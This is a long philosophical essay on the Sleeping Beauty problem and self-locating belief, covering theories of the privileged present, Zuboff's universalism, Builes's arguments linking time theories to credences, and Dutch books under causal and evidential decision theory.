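Another common argument starts from the relief we express when a headache ends and we say "Thank goodness that's over!" A B-theorist can say that the headache is earlier than the remark, but that doesn't seem to be what the speaker is thankful for. Conitzer changes the example by giving the headache to John, who is on a two-month retreat abroad and cannot communicate. John always gets a headache at this time of year, lasting either one day or two, and a friend hopes that it will be short. It does not seem to matter to her whether John's possible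 second day of pain is today or was yesterday, though it would matter a great deal if the headache were her own. A study by Eugene Caruso and co-authors (2008) found a similar pattern. People wanted more compensation for a task when they imagined doing it in the future than in the past, but the difference disappeared when they imagined someone else doing it.

Conitzer also claims that the combined theory avoids some standard objections to the A-theory. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so it is hard to make sense of a now that extends across all of space. The privileged point in the combined theory, which he calls the "I-Now", is located where one observer is, so it does not need to extend across space. Time travel is also less of a problem. A traveller who sets off to see dinosaurs can look forward to seeing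 them if the I-Now goes with her, but not if the now belongs to the whole universe, since the dinosaurs are then in the past.

The theory leaves open how the I-Now moves, or whether it moves at all. It might follow one person from birth to death and never belong to anyone else. It might jump to another individual when that person dies, perhaps only forwards in time or to any life it has not yet visited. Or it might jump back and forth between living people. Hare's remarks suggest different versions. In one passage he marvels that nothing was present for millions of years until he was born. In another he imagines dying a happy philosopher, after which the present experiences are those of a battery chicken.

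Conitzer thinks the combined theory is better than the A-theory without a privileged self, but he doesn't argue that it is true. The view that neither times nor selves are privileged remains an alternative. Many readers will find a privileged self so implausible that they take his argument as a reason to give up the A-theory.

### What a present awakening would show about the coin

If only one experience is present, Beauty's answer depends on which other experiences might have been the present one instead. The calculations below are illustrations and do not come from Hare, Conitzer or the other work discussed above. Suppose the simulated world in Fonda's headset contains the Sleeping Beauty experiment. Fonda forgets her own life, as in Case B, but this time she knows the rule that determines what the headset shows. She finds herself seeing through Beauty's eyes just after Beauty has woken.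 How confident should she be that the simulated coin landed Heads?

Suppose first that the headset always shows exactly one of Beauty's awakenings, selected at random if there are two. Fonda was certain to see an awakening whichever way the coin landed, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. If she learns it is Monday, her credence rises to 2/3, as David Lewis said it should.

Now suppose the headset picks Monday or Tuesday at random and shows whatever is there, including darkness if Beauty is asleep. The chance of seeing an awakening is 1/2 if the coin landed Heads and 1 if it landed Tails. Seeing one rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday.

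P(Heads | the present experience is an awakening) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads rises to 1/2. These are Elga's figures.

Finally, suppose that the lab has a headset for every awakening and that someone is wearing each one. No awakening is privileged, because each is displayed on some headset. Fonda knew this would be true whether the coin landed Heads or Tails, so she faces the original dispute between halfers and thirders again.

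| Where presence can be | Chance of a present awakening after Heads | Chance after Tails | Credence in Heads | Credence in Heads on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On exactly one awakening | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| On either day, asleep or awake | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No awakening is privileged | not defined | not defined | disputed | disputed |

Halfers and thirders can therefore both appeal to presence, but they need different assumptions about it. The halfer's assumption fits Conitzer's claim that only experiences can be present, since a dreamless sleeper has no experience that could be present. But the assumption has an odd consequence if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. Let q be the chance that Monday's awakening is the present one if the coin lands Tails.

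P(Heads | the present awakening is on Monday) = 1 / (1 + q)

If q is less than 1, whether Monday's awakening is present depends statistically on a coin that nobody has tossed yet. The halfer can avoid this by setting q to 1, so that presence always falls on Monday. Beauty's credence in Heads is then 1/2 throughout, and she should wake up certain that it is Monday, as steadfast halfers say. But it is hard to see why presence should stop after one awakening and never reach Tuesday.

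The thirder's assumption requires that there might have been no present experience. According to McDaniel, Hare allows this, because he thinks it is possible that no one has present experiences. He also thinks that someone else might have had them, which suggests a different way to reach a similar answer. Suppose that exactly one experience is present, and that it was equally likely to be any of Beauty's awakenings or any of M experiences that other people have, where M does not depend on the coin. The chance that one of Beauty's awakenings is present is then 1/(M + 1) after Heads and 2/(M + 2) after Tails.

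P(Heads | one of Beauty's awakenings is present) = (M + 2) / (3M + 4)

This is 1/2 if M is 0, about 0.35 if M is 10, and almost exactly 1/3 if M is in the billions. The arithmetic is the same as for the Self-Sampling Assumption with a broad reference class. Someone who takes Hare's view therefore has a reason to side with the thirders if she thinks that she might have been anyone, but not if she thinks that presence could only have belonged to Beauty.

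If Conitzer's moving I-Now follows Beauty through the week, it is like a headset that plays her whole life in order and wipes Fonda's memory whenever the researchers wipe Beauty's. None of the rules above works this way. After Tails, both awakenings are present, one after the other. Fonda will see at least one awakening however the coin lands, and she cannot tell which one she is seeing, so her problem is exactly Beauty's. The version of the theory that seems most natural for a single human life therefore does not help Beauty.

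Fonda could calculate an answer under the first two rules only because she knew how the headset worked. Nobody knows a law that determines which experience is present, or the probability that a given experience is. The equal chances in these examples come from a principle of indifference, and Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality requires no such principle. Her argument draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one describes them. She concludes that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating credences, and that in practice they reflect our goals.

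If Adlam is right, Elga's argument loses its first step, which divides credence in Tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Suppose Beauty gives Monday a share m of her credence in Tails and still accepts Elga's other step, that Heads/Monday and Tails/Monday are equally probable. Her credence in Heads is then m / (1 + m), which is 1/3 if m is 1/2 but can be anything from 0 to 1/2 as m varies. The halfer's credence of 1/2 in Heads on waking does not depend on m, though Lewis's credence of 2/3 after Beauty learns that it is Monday does.

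### Is every experience present?

Many philosophers would reject the question "why are my experiences live?" On their deflationary view, every experience is present from the point of view of the person having it, just as every place is "here" for the people who are there. The question then means "why are my experiences live for me?", and the answer is trivial. Markosian similarly thinks that a person's evidence supports the belief that she is one conscious organism among many, including salamanders and seals, and that presence is a relation between an experience and the organism that has it.

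The objection is especially awkward for anyone who wants to use presence as evidence about the coin. Suppose the coin lands Tails and only Monday's awakening is present without qualification. Beauty will still wake on Tuesday and think "this experience is present". Her brain may be in exactly the same state as on Monday, and she has the same reasons for the thought. If the thought is false on Tuesday, she can't tell the day when she is right from the day when she is wrong, so it is unclear how she could know on either day that her experience is present. If instead we judge the thought from her point of view at the time, as Hare judges what people say about presence, it is true at every awakening, so she can't use it to rule anything out.

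McDaniel raises the related possibility that presence belongs to a family of properties, a different one for each point of view, so that Hare's experiences have one special property and yours have another. This would explain why each person's experiences are present from that person's point of view. McDaniel uses this possibility against Hare's claim that one's own pains are worse than other people's, which would no longer follow. But if each of Beauty's awakenings also has its own special property, there is again no single presence whose location could give her evidence about the coin.

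Hellie thinks that the trivial answer leaves something out. We could write down every subject's experiences, add that each is live from its own subject's perspective, and still not have said which of them is live. Fonda's Case B gives this some support, because the trivial answer is wrong there. Alpha's view appears, but someone could change that with a few lines of code. Conitzer points out that we can sensibly ask "why does this perspective appear?" in Case B, even without adding "to me", and that the answer is the display code. A deflationist can grant this and reply that Fonda is a second subject outside the simulation, whereas we have no evidence of a second subject outside our world.

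Even if Hellie is right, it follows only that there is a real fact about which experience is present. Beauty also needs to know how likely that fact was after Heads and after Tails, and she cannot learn this from the vertiginous question.

### Zuboff and the single subject

Arnold Zuboff, who devised the first versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem, thinks that only its immediacy makes an experience mine. He accepts that every experience has this same immediacy for whoever has it, and concludes that all experiences are mine and that there is only one subject, who is every conscious being. He calls this view universalism and defends it at length in *Finding Myself*, which was published in 2025 with a foreword by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, according to Closer To Truth's *Arnold Zuboff*.

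The obvious difficulty is that I don't feel your toothache. According to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, a summary that includes a reply from Zuboff, his explanation is that the contents of different brains are not connected, so the experience in each brain seems to be the only one that is mine. He compares this to a person who has seen only one red thing and believes that redness belongs to that thing alone.

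In one of Zuboff's arguments, you and an exact duplicate lie unconscious side by side while surgeons swap your parts, one small piece at a time. No single swap seems to make you change places, yet once they have swapped everything, you seem to have done so. Zuboff's solution is that you were in both places all along and will experience both awakenings. Someone could instead conclude that there is no precise point at which the change happens.

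Zuboff considers a different argument, based on probability, decisive. In his example, countless sleepers occupy separate rooms in a hotel. The organisers play either a hard game, in which they wake one sleeper chosen at random, or an easy game, in which they wake everyone. If you find yourself awake, you should be almost certain that they played the easy game. Zuboff thinks that the ordinary view of personal identity makes birth a hard game. On that view, you exist only because one particular sperm, out of about 200 million, reached the egg at your conception, and the same had to happen at the conception of each of your ancestors, so the odds against you are enormous after only three conceptions.

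(200,000,000)³ = 8 × 10²⁴

If universalism is true, you would have existed whichever sperm had fertilised the egg, as long as someone was conscious. Suppose that your initial credence in universalism is one in a million, and that your existence was certain if it is true and had a probability of 1 in 8 × 10²⁴ if it is false. After conditioning on your existence, you should favour universalism by about 8 × 10¹⁸ to 1. With a few more generations of ancestors, the argument would outweigh almost any initial doubt, much as the Self-Indication Assumption outweighs the evidence in Bostrom's example of the two cosmological theories.

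Closer To Truth's summary mentions the objection that this is a selection effect, since only people who came into existence can wonder at their luck. Zuboff replies that someone was bound to be lucky, but that on the ordinary view it would almost certainly have been someone else. He adds that a player in the hotel could not reason about the games if she were still asleep, but can still reason correctly about them once awake. He seems to be right about the hotel, and halfers can accept that inference too, because each player really might have stayed asleep.

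The comparison with birth is much weaker. A sleeper in the hotel exists whichever game the organisers play, but a person who was never conceived does not exist at all. To think you were lucky to exist, you have to think of yourself as one of the merely possible people, who might have been left out. Halfers reject this way of thinking. Thirders can reject it too if they agree with Schwarz that it matters whether the missing person is asleep or never existed.

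The two cases also differ because the hotel's easy game wakes more people than the hard one, which makes the person in your room more likely to wake. Universalism does not cause any more people to be born. The human being reading this sentence was just as unlikely to be conceived if universalism is true as if it is false, because universalism makes no difference to which sperm fertilizes which egg. If you use all your evidence, as Neal recommends, it includes which human being you are, and universalism makes it no more probable that a human being with exactly those memories and experiences exists. Zuboff would probably answer that under universalism any other human being would also have been you. But this matters only if "I exist" is a separate piece of evidence from "this human being exists", and many people who hold the ordinary view would deny that it is.

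If universalism were true, that would not settle which answer Beauty should give, because no awakening would be more hers than any other. But thirders could no longer avoid Leitgeb's conclusion about eternal recurrence by counting only their own awakenings, because every awakening in every cycle of the universe would be theirs.

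## Whether theories of time change what an awakened agent should believe

Theories of the self differ on which awakenings are Beauty's, while theories of time differ on which awakenings exist. Suppose the coin has landed Tails and Beauty is awake on Monday. On some theories of time, her Tuesday awakening already exists at a later time, and on others it does not exist yet.

Presentists hold that only present things exist, so no part of reality now contains dinosaurs, though it once did. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things all exist. Growing block theorists accept past and present things but not future ones, so reality grows as time passes and the present is its latest moment. Shrinking block theorists, who are rare, accept present and future things but not past ones. Moving spotlight theorists agree with eternalists about what exists but add that one time has the special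 property of being present. All of these views except ordinary eternalism are forms of the A-theory. Conitzer (2020) argues that A-theorists should privilege a self as well as a time.

Philosophers usually choose between presentism and eternalism on metaphysical grounds or by appeal to physics. Builes (2018), in *Self‐Locating Evidence and the Metaphysics of Time*, argues that ordinary observation also bears on the choice. If he is right, an agent who has lost track of time should expect to see different things depending on which theory is true, so what she sees is evidence about which one is.

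### Three rooms at two times

Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), defends this reasoning with a rule he calls Center Indifference. Under this rule, you must give equal credence to any two positions that belong to the same possible world and fit your evidence. He takes a possible world to be the whole of reality, which includes every time for an eternalist but only the present for a presentist. On the presentist view, people who live at different times therefore belong to different possible worlds, so the rule does not require a presentist to give their positions equal credence.

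His example has three observers who are exact duplicates. At one time there is a single room, marked "1" on the outside. At a later time there are two rooms, marked "1" and "2". Each observer knows all this but cannot see the label on her own room. An eternalist thinks that all three observers exist and that two of them are in a room marked "1". A presentist might give each time a credence of 1/2 and then divide the later time's share between its two rooms.

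P("1" | eternalism) = 2/3

P("1" | presentism) = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

An observer who steps outside and sees a "2" should therefore become more confident of eternalism. If she started with equal credence in the two theories, her credence in eternalism should rise to 4/7 if she sees a "2" and fall to 8/17 if she sees a "1".

Builes says that the presentist's 3/4 is permissible but not required. A presentist who thought she was twice as likely to be at the time with two observers would also arrive at 2/3, and the label would then be no evidence. Thirders let the number of awakenings count in favour of Tails, so a presentist thirder has a reason to weight the times this way.

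### Two rooms and a growing block

In *Look at the time!* (2022), Builes extends the argument to the growing and shrinking blocks. He starts from the epistemic objection to the growing block. In David Braddon-Mitchell's version, Caesar still exists in the past, crossing the Rubicon and believing that he is doing so in the present. He is wrong, because the edge of reality has moved on by more than 2,000 years. But his grounds for the belief seem as good as ours, so it is unclear how we know that we are not in his position. Builes takes from this the premise that, if the growing block theory is true, an agent cannot be certain that she is at the edge.

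He imagines a universe with a finite history in which only two observers ever live. They are exact duplicates in duplicate rooms, one living earlier than the other. The earlier room has a "1" on the outside and the later room has a "2". You are one of these observers, and you know the set-up. How confident should you be that you will find a "1" on your room?

If eternalism is true, both observers exist and your credence that you are in the first room should be 1/2. If the growing block theory is true, your credence depends on how far you think reality has grown. If the edge of reality has passed the first room but not reached the second, only the first room exists, so you must be in it. Otherwise both rooms exist and you divide your credence equally between them. Your credence that you are in the first room should then be g + (1 − g)/2, where g is your credence, supposing the growing block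 theory is true, that only the first room exists.

P("1" | growing block) = g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2

On the shrinking block theory, the first room may already have ceased to exist. Conditional on that theory, let s be your credence that the first room is gone and the second remains.

P("1" | shrinking block) = (1 − s)/2

If g and s are above zero, finding a "1" supports the growing block over eternalism, and eternalism over the shrinking block. If g is 0.2, someone undecided between the growing block and eternalism becomes about 55 per cent confident of the growing block. Builes thinks such cases are common. If you wake up during a busy week unsure whether it is Wednesday or Thursday, finding out that it is Wednesday is evidence for the growing block.

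Whether you have gained any evidence overall depends on whether halfers or thirders are right. Suppose a thirder, before taking her own existence into account, is undecided between eternalism and the growing block, and gives the edge a 1/3 chance of being between the two rooms. She then compares the number of observers who exist on each theory, which is 2 on eternalism and on average 5/3 on the growing block. Her credence in the growing block therefore starts at 5/11, and g becomes 0.2. Finding a "1" only brings that credence back to 1/2, while finding a "2" lowers it to 2/5.

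Someone who follows the Halfer Rule has the same figures after looking, but her credence beforehand is 1/2. Builes, who has defended this rule, points out that his example still gives the rule's followers evidence. Seeing a "1" on the door rules out the hypothesis that the first room has vanished, and seeing a "2" rules out the hypothesis that the second does not exist yet. But under this rule, learning that it is early no longer supports the growing block over eternalism. The follower also knows in advance that looking at the door will either lower her credence in the growing block or leave it unchanged, much like the fault Conitzer found in the rule with his two-coin example.

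### The effect on Beauty's credence in Heads

*Look at the time!* does not apply these figures to Sleeping Beauty, but one can. Elga argues first that the two Tails awakenings deserve equal credence, and then that Heads/Monday and Tails/Monday do. On the growing block view the first step fails, because after Tails the Tuesday awakening may not exist yet. If the second step still holds, Beauty's credences in Heads/Monday, Tails/Monday and Tails/Tuesday are in the ratio (1 + g) : (1 + g) : (1 − g).

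P(Heads | growing block) = (1 + g) / (3 + g)

In the table, m stands for the share of her credence in Tails that Beauty gives to Monday.

| Theory | Monday's share of Tails | Credence in Heads | If g and s are 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternalism | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Growing block | (1 + g)/2 | (1 + g)/(3 + g) | 0.375 |
| Shrinking block | (1 − s)/2 | (1 − s)/(3 − s) | 0.286 |
| Presentism | m, which Center Indifference does not fix | m/(1 + m) | not fixed |

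A value of 0.2 for g is far too high for a real experiment. Builes suggests a natural value for g is the time between the two rooms divided by the time from the first room to the end of time. With awakenings a day apart, g is 0.2 only if time ends five days after the first one. If time ends after a year, Beauty's credence in Heads is about 0.334. If it lasts another ten billion years, g is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and her credence differs from 1/3 by less than one part in ten trillion.

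If the future is infinite, this measure makes g exactly zero and the argument fails. Builes replies that cosmologists disagree about whether the future is infinite, so we should give some credence to its being finite. Builes's 2020 draft of *Look At The Time!* adds that we should give the universe a non-zero chance of ending within some finite number of years. This keeps g above zero but makes it even smaller, because we must multiply an already tiny fraction by the chance that the future is finite. On this reply, looking at the time is still evidence in principle, but it gives Beauty no reason to change her answer. Substantial evidence about time would have to come from elsewhere, and Builes and Impagnatiello argue in *An Empirical Argument for Presentism* that a neglected aspect of our best physical theories supports presentism.

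Halfers can still answer 1/2 on the growing block, though Lewis's credence in Heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday becomes 2/(3 + g), slightly below 2/3. Presentism is a more serious problem for them because it undermines their argument that waking rules out no possible world. For a presentist, facts about what day it is are facts about what reality contains, so "the coin landed Heads and it is Tuesday" describes a possible world. Beauty is asleep in that world, so waking rules it out. If a presentist gives each of the four combinations of coin and day a prior credence of 1/4, even the Halfer Rule gives Heads a credence of 1/3.

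A halfer can reply that Beauty knew on Sunday that it was not Tuesday, so she had no credence in that world to lose and should keep her Sunday credence in Heads. This reply requires a norm connecting beliefs at different times, which Hedden and other time-slicers reject. A presentist time-slicer who accepts those prior credences should therefore answer 1/3, although Builes argued that time-slicers should be double halfers. Here a theory of time changes the answer, regardless of how long the gap between the awakenings is.

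### Refusing to divide credence equally

All of these results depend on applying Center Indifference to what exists. Builes considers a rival rule that treats all positions in the history of one's universe equally, whether past, present or future. Under that rule, the answer in the two-room case is 1/2 on every theory of time, and the theory has no effect on how Beauty divides her credence in Tails.

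Builes admits that he has no decisive argument against the rival rule. He thinks stopping at one's own universe is arbitrary if other universes are equally real, just as stopping at one's own planet would be. He also notes that many presentists regard the future as open, in which case there may be no fact about who will exist and no complete list of positions to treat equally. Neither point seems to matter much in Beauty's case, because her experiment takes place in one universe and, once the coin has landed, the experiment's rules determine when she will wake.

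Brian Weatherson rejects equal division more generally. He suggests that in some such cases an agent should have an imprecise credence, covering a range of values that might be as wide as 0 to 1. Builes replies that any narrower range would seem arbitrary, and that with the full range you would not count as more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you are in a particular one of two duplicate rooms. Builes also argues for equal credence from a case in which someone will torture the occupant of one of the two rooms. If you are more confident that you are in the safe room, so is your duplicate, who has the same evidence, and each of you thinks the other is the likely victim. Equal credence avoids this disagreement, though a halfer or thirder could accept the disagreement as a harmless result of there being two people.

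Equal division also leads to conclusions that Builes himself does not accept. In *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?* (2023), Builes and Hare describe three metaphysical views which together imply that every human body contains an enormous number of overlapping conscious beings. One extra particle roughly doubles the number of parts, so almost all conscious beings on Earth would be parts of its heaviest conscious animal, presumably a whale. If you were equally likely to be any of them, finding that you are human would be overwhelming evidence against the three views. Builes and Hare say the earlier arguments about time have the same structure, but neither accepts this argument. One refuses to condition on purely indexical information, and the other refuses to spread credence equally over beings that are aware of exactly the same things. This is the closest the later literature comes to a critical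 response, since the five works that PhilArchive lists as citing the 2018 article are all by Builes, alone or with a co-author.

### Knowing that one is at the edge

A growing block theorist can also deny that past and present people have the same evidence. Russell (2015), in *Temporary Safety Hazards*, points out that indifference applies only to possibilities that fit one's evidence, and that two people whose experiences feel the same may have different evidence. *What Is It Like to Be Past?* develops such a reply, arguing that we are directly acquainted with the presentness of our experiences. Peter Forrest holds that the past is real but dead, so nobody in it is conscious. If either is right, Beauty can tell when she wakes that she is at the edge of reality. She then has only one position to consider for each stage of the block's growth, as she would if presentism were true, and the formula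 with g no longer applies to her.

Heathwood (2005) objects that Forrest's reply would need the kind of complicated account of truths about the past that presentists need and growing block theorists had hoped to avoid. According to Miller's *The New Growing Block Theory*, recent defenders of the theory have moved closer to presentism in this respect to meet the epistemic objection.

Russell thinks the epistemic objection works better without indifference. His version assumes that you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it. If the growing block theory is true, a belief that a certain time is present still exists, on the same basis, after that time has passed, and it is then false. Presentists avoid the problem because, on their view, the past belief no longer exists. Moving spotlight theorists face it too, but Builes sets their theory aside because his own argument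 does not apply to it. Both rooms exist wherever the spotlight is, so the credence in being in the first room remains 1/2, and a thirder who believes in a moving spotlight can answer 1/3, as an eternalist would.

Some philosophers, including Craig Callender and Ulrich Meyer, doubt that the debate about which times exist is substantive. They may think it is merely verbal, or that there is no fact of the matter. Builes replies that if the theories predict different observations, even a strict logical positivist should regard the debate as substantive. But the theories agree about the whole history of the two rooms. If someone repeated the experiment a million times, half of all the observers who ever lived would find a "1" on the door, whichever theory was true. The predictions differ only for an agent who already thinks her credences should depend on whether other observers exist, rather than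 on whether they have existed or will exist. Someone who sees no real difference between these has no reason to accept Builes's conditional credences.

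## Pairing beliefs with a decision theory instead of settling the metaphysics

A designer who cannot settle the metaphysics of self and time must still build a system that acts. Conitzer suggests that any theory of self-locating belief may work if it is paired with the right decision theory. His suggestion comes from a literature on betting, in which philosophers tried to show that halfers or thirders would lose money and found that the outcome depends on how Sleeping Beauty makes decisions as well as on what she believes.

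### Two ways to rank acts

Suppose two self-driving cars of the same make meet on a narrow road. Each car's AI can drive aggressively or defensively, and its only task is to do well for its own passengers. Conitzer describes a case of this kind without giving payoffs, but the payoffs to the first car might be these:

| | Second car defensive | Second car aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| First car defensive | 3 | 0 |
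| First car aggressive | 4 | 1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The first car's choice has no effect on the second car's, and the first car gains 1 by driving aggressively whatever the second does, so an AI that follows CDT drives aggressively. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Both cars run the same program, so they almost certainly make the same choice. An AI that follows EDT therefore compares 3 for both driving defensively with 1 for both driving aggressively, and drives defensively. According to Conitzer, the vast majority of economists and game theorists follow CDT, often without knowing it.

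After Tails, Beauty's two awakenings are like the two cars. Her choice on Monday has no effect on her choice on Tuesday, because she forgets it. But Monday's choice is excellent evidence of Tuesday's, because she will be in the same state of mind and have the same reasons. Winkler imagines that at every awakening she can accept a bet that takes $3 from her bank account if the coin landed Heads and adds $2 if it landed Tails. If she follows CDT, she considers only the bet in front of her. If she follows EDT, she assumes that if the coin landed Tails and she accepts now, she also accepts on the other day, so she counts the $2 twice.

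Thirder with CDT: (1/3 × −3) + (2/3 × 2) = 1/3

Halfer with CDT: (1/2 × −3) + (1/2 × 2) = −1/2

Halfer with EDT: (1/2 × −3) + (1/2 × 4) = 1/2

Accepting the bet every time leaves Beauty $3 worse off after Heads and $4 better off after Tails, so it is a good plan. A halfer who follows CDT rejects the bet, but a halfer who follows EDT accepts it, as does a thirder who follows CDT. We therefore can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets unless we know which decision theory she follows.

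### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Many philosophers take vulnerability to one as a sign that the agent's credences are flawed. Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) presents it with the following numbers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands Tails. At each awakening he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed Heads.

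| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday bet | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who considers each bet separately finds all of them fair. If she accepts them all, she loses 5 however the coin lands. (She is indifferent to fair bets, but the bookmaker can improve the terms slightly so that she prefers to accept.)

In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) object that Hitchcock's Dutch book works only if Beauty follows CDT. Their objection builds on an observation by Arntzenius. If she follows EDT, she calculates that accepting the awakening bet gains her 10 after Heads and costs her 20 after Tails, so a halfer expects to lose 5 and declines.

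Pust defends halfers elsewhere, but he and Draper offered their own Dutch book argument for 1/3. In their version, Beauty learns that it is Monday and then bets. Lewis's halfer now has a credence of 2/3 in Heads, so she will pay 20 for a bet that returns 30 on Heads. If she has also bought Hitchcock's Sunday bet, she loses 5 either way. Following EDT doesn't prevent this loss, because she knows that the Monday bet is offered only once. Double halfers avoid the loss because their credence in Heads stays at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday.

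Hitchcock describes two bets that guarantee a thirder a loss, but they are unfair because the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday, which Beauty doesn't. On Sunday she pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on Heads, and on Monday the bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and returns 30 on Tails. A thirder accepts both and loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. If he offered the second bet at every awakening, she would win 10 twice after Tails and come out 5 ahead. If she knew that he offered it only on Mondays, she would learn the day from the offer, her credence in Tails would fall to 1/2, and she would refuse. To keep the contest fair, Hitchcock has the bookmaker sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty. Hitchcock's own Dutch book against halfers meets this condition, and it works even if Beauty knows the bookmaker's whole strategy from the start.

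Schwarz argues in a blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, that a sure loss does not show that Beauty is irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

### Briggs's result

In 2010 Rachael Briggs proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are safe from Dutch books. The proof covers the Sleeping Beauty problem and variants in which Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

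Let P(W) be the probability of a possible world W before the experiment, N(W) the number of awakenings in it, and x(W) the amount that a bet pays at each of them. In both combinations Beauty accepts the bet when the following sum is positive:

sum over all worlds W of P(W) × N(W) × x(W)

A thirder multiplies the probability of each world W by N(W), its number of awakenings, when she forms her credences, and CDT then has her count the bet once. A halfer leaves the probabilities alone, but EDT has her count the bet once for every awakening. A halfer with CDT never multiplies by N(W), and a thirder with EDT does so twice. Briggs gave a Dutch book against the thirder with EDT too. On Sunday Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails. At each awakening she takes another that loses 20 on Heads and wins 5 on Tails. Because she wakes twice on Tails, she loses 5 in total however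 the coin lands.

| | Hitchcock's bet (+10 on Heads, −10 on Tails) | Briggs's bet (−20 on Heads, +5 on Tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 0 | −7.5 |
| Halfer with EDT | −5 | −5 |
| Thirder with CDT | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Thirder with EDT | −10 | 0 |

A value of 0 means a small extra payment is enough to get Beauty to accept a sure loss. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory and a thirder who follows causal decision theory reject both bets.

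Some halfers use this result to answer Hitchcock's argument. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), for example, defends the answer 1/2 and replies that CDT does not suit Beauty's problem. But Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always wakes with the same information. Few real systems would meet that condition, so a designer usually can't rely on the proof to show that either combination will do.

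### The white, black and grey rooms

Conitzer's Dutch book against EDT uses rooms of different colours. The researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and she can see the colour of her room each time, but by Tuesday she has forgotten the Monday waking. A fair coin decides whether the Monday room is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", decides the colour of the Tuesday room. If it lands on "grey", the room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", the room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black.

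On Sunday Beauty can buy a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands Grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin landed Opposite. Nobody offers her a bet in a grey room. Each of the four possible worlds has a probability of 1/4.

| | White, Grey | White, Opposite | Black, Opposite | Black, Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday room | white | white | black | black |
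| Tuesday room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| All later bets | −24 | +18 | +18 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three worlds remain possible, and in each exactly one of her two awakenings is in a white room, so halfers and thirders should agree on a credence of 1/3 in each world. Her credence that the second coin landed Opposite is therefore 2/3. If she follows CDT, she expects the bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, so she refuses to pay 24 for it.

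With EDT, she notices that she would face the same choice in a black room. If she accepts in the white room, she almost certainly accepts in the black room too, so she counts a gain of 18 if the coin landed Opposite.

(2/3 × 18) − (1/3 × 24) = 4

She accepts, whether she is a halfer or a thirder, and ends up with a sure loss of 2.

According to Conitzer, her mistake lies in which black rooms she considers. Accepting in a black room does harm only if the Monday room is black and the Tuesday room is grey, and seeing a white room rules that out. She therefore counts the gains her decision brings in black rooms but never the losses.

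Conitzer suggests that a thirder who follows CDT would attribute EDT's success for halfers in the original problem to two errors that cancel exactly. A halfer gives too little credence to worlds with many indistinguishable awakenings, and EDT makes her count her act too many times in those worlds. In the coloured rooms, she can tell the white and black awakenings apart, so her credences contain no such error. But the awakenings are alike enough for her choice in one to be evidence about her choice in the other, so EDT still makes her count her act too many times.

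An evidential decision theorist could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible unless Beauty has some special reason to think that colour affects her decisions. If we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The link between the two rooms doesn't have to be perfect, either. Let k be the amount by which accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black one. Accepting then looks better than declining by

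2/3 × (9 + 9k) − 1/3 × 24 = 6k − 2

so the book succeeds whenever k is more than 1/3.

A variant without forgetting matters more for software. In it, two psychological twins who cannot communicate take Beauty's place. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. They bet from a shared account and both want it to grow. If they follow EDT, they lose in the same way Beauty does. Conitzer concedes that a sure loss by two agents together is less clearly a sign of irrationality than a sure loss by one. But the twins have the same goal, so their loss can't be explained by the conflicts of interest that often lead rational agents to leave everyone worse off. Two nodes of one AI system that share an objective but no data are in the twins' position, and their designer can see that they will lose if they follow EDT without deciding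 whether they are one agent or two.

According to Winkler, Conitzer refuted Briggs's idea that evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Briggs's theorem still holds for the cases it covers, but it does not show that a halfer can rely on evidential decision theory in general.

### When each act pays separately

A Dutch book can show that a combination fails in one case, but a designer wants to know that it succeeds in a large class of cases. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (*de se* means self-locating), Conitzer (2015) proves that thirders who follow CDT succeed in what he calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's acts must not change how many awakenings she has or what she knows at any of them. Each act must also change her total payoff by the same amount whatever she does at her other awakenings. Ordinary bets meet both conditions.

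His proposition is that in every additive game, a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest possible ex ante expected payoff, meaning the payoff she would expect before she first wakes. A halfer who follows CDT sometimes gets less.

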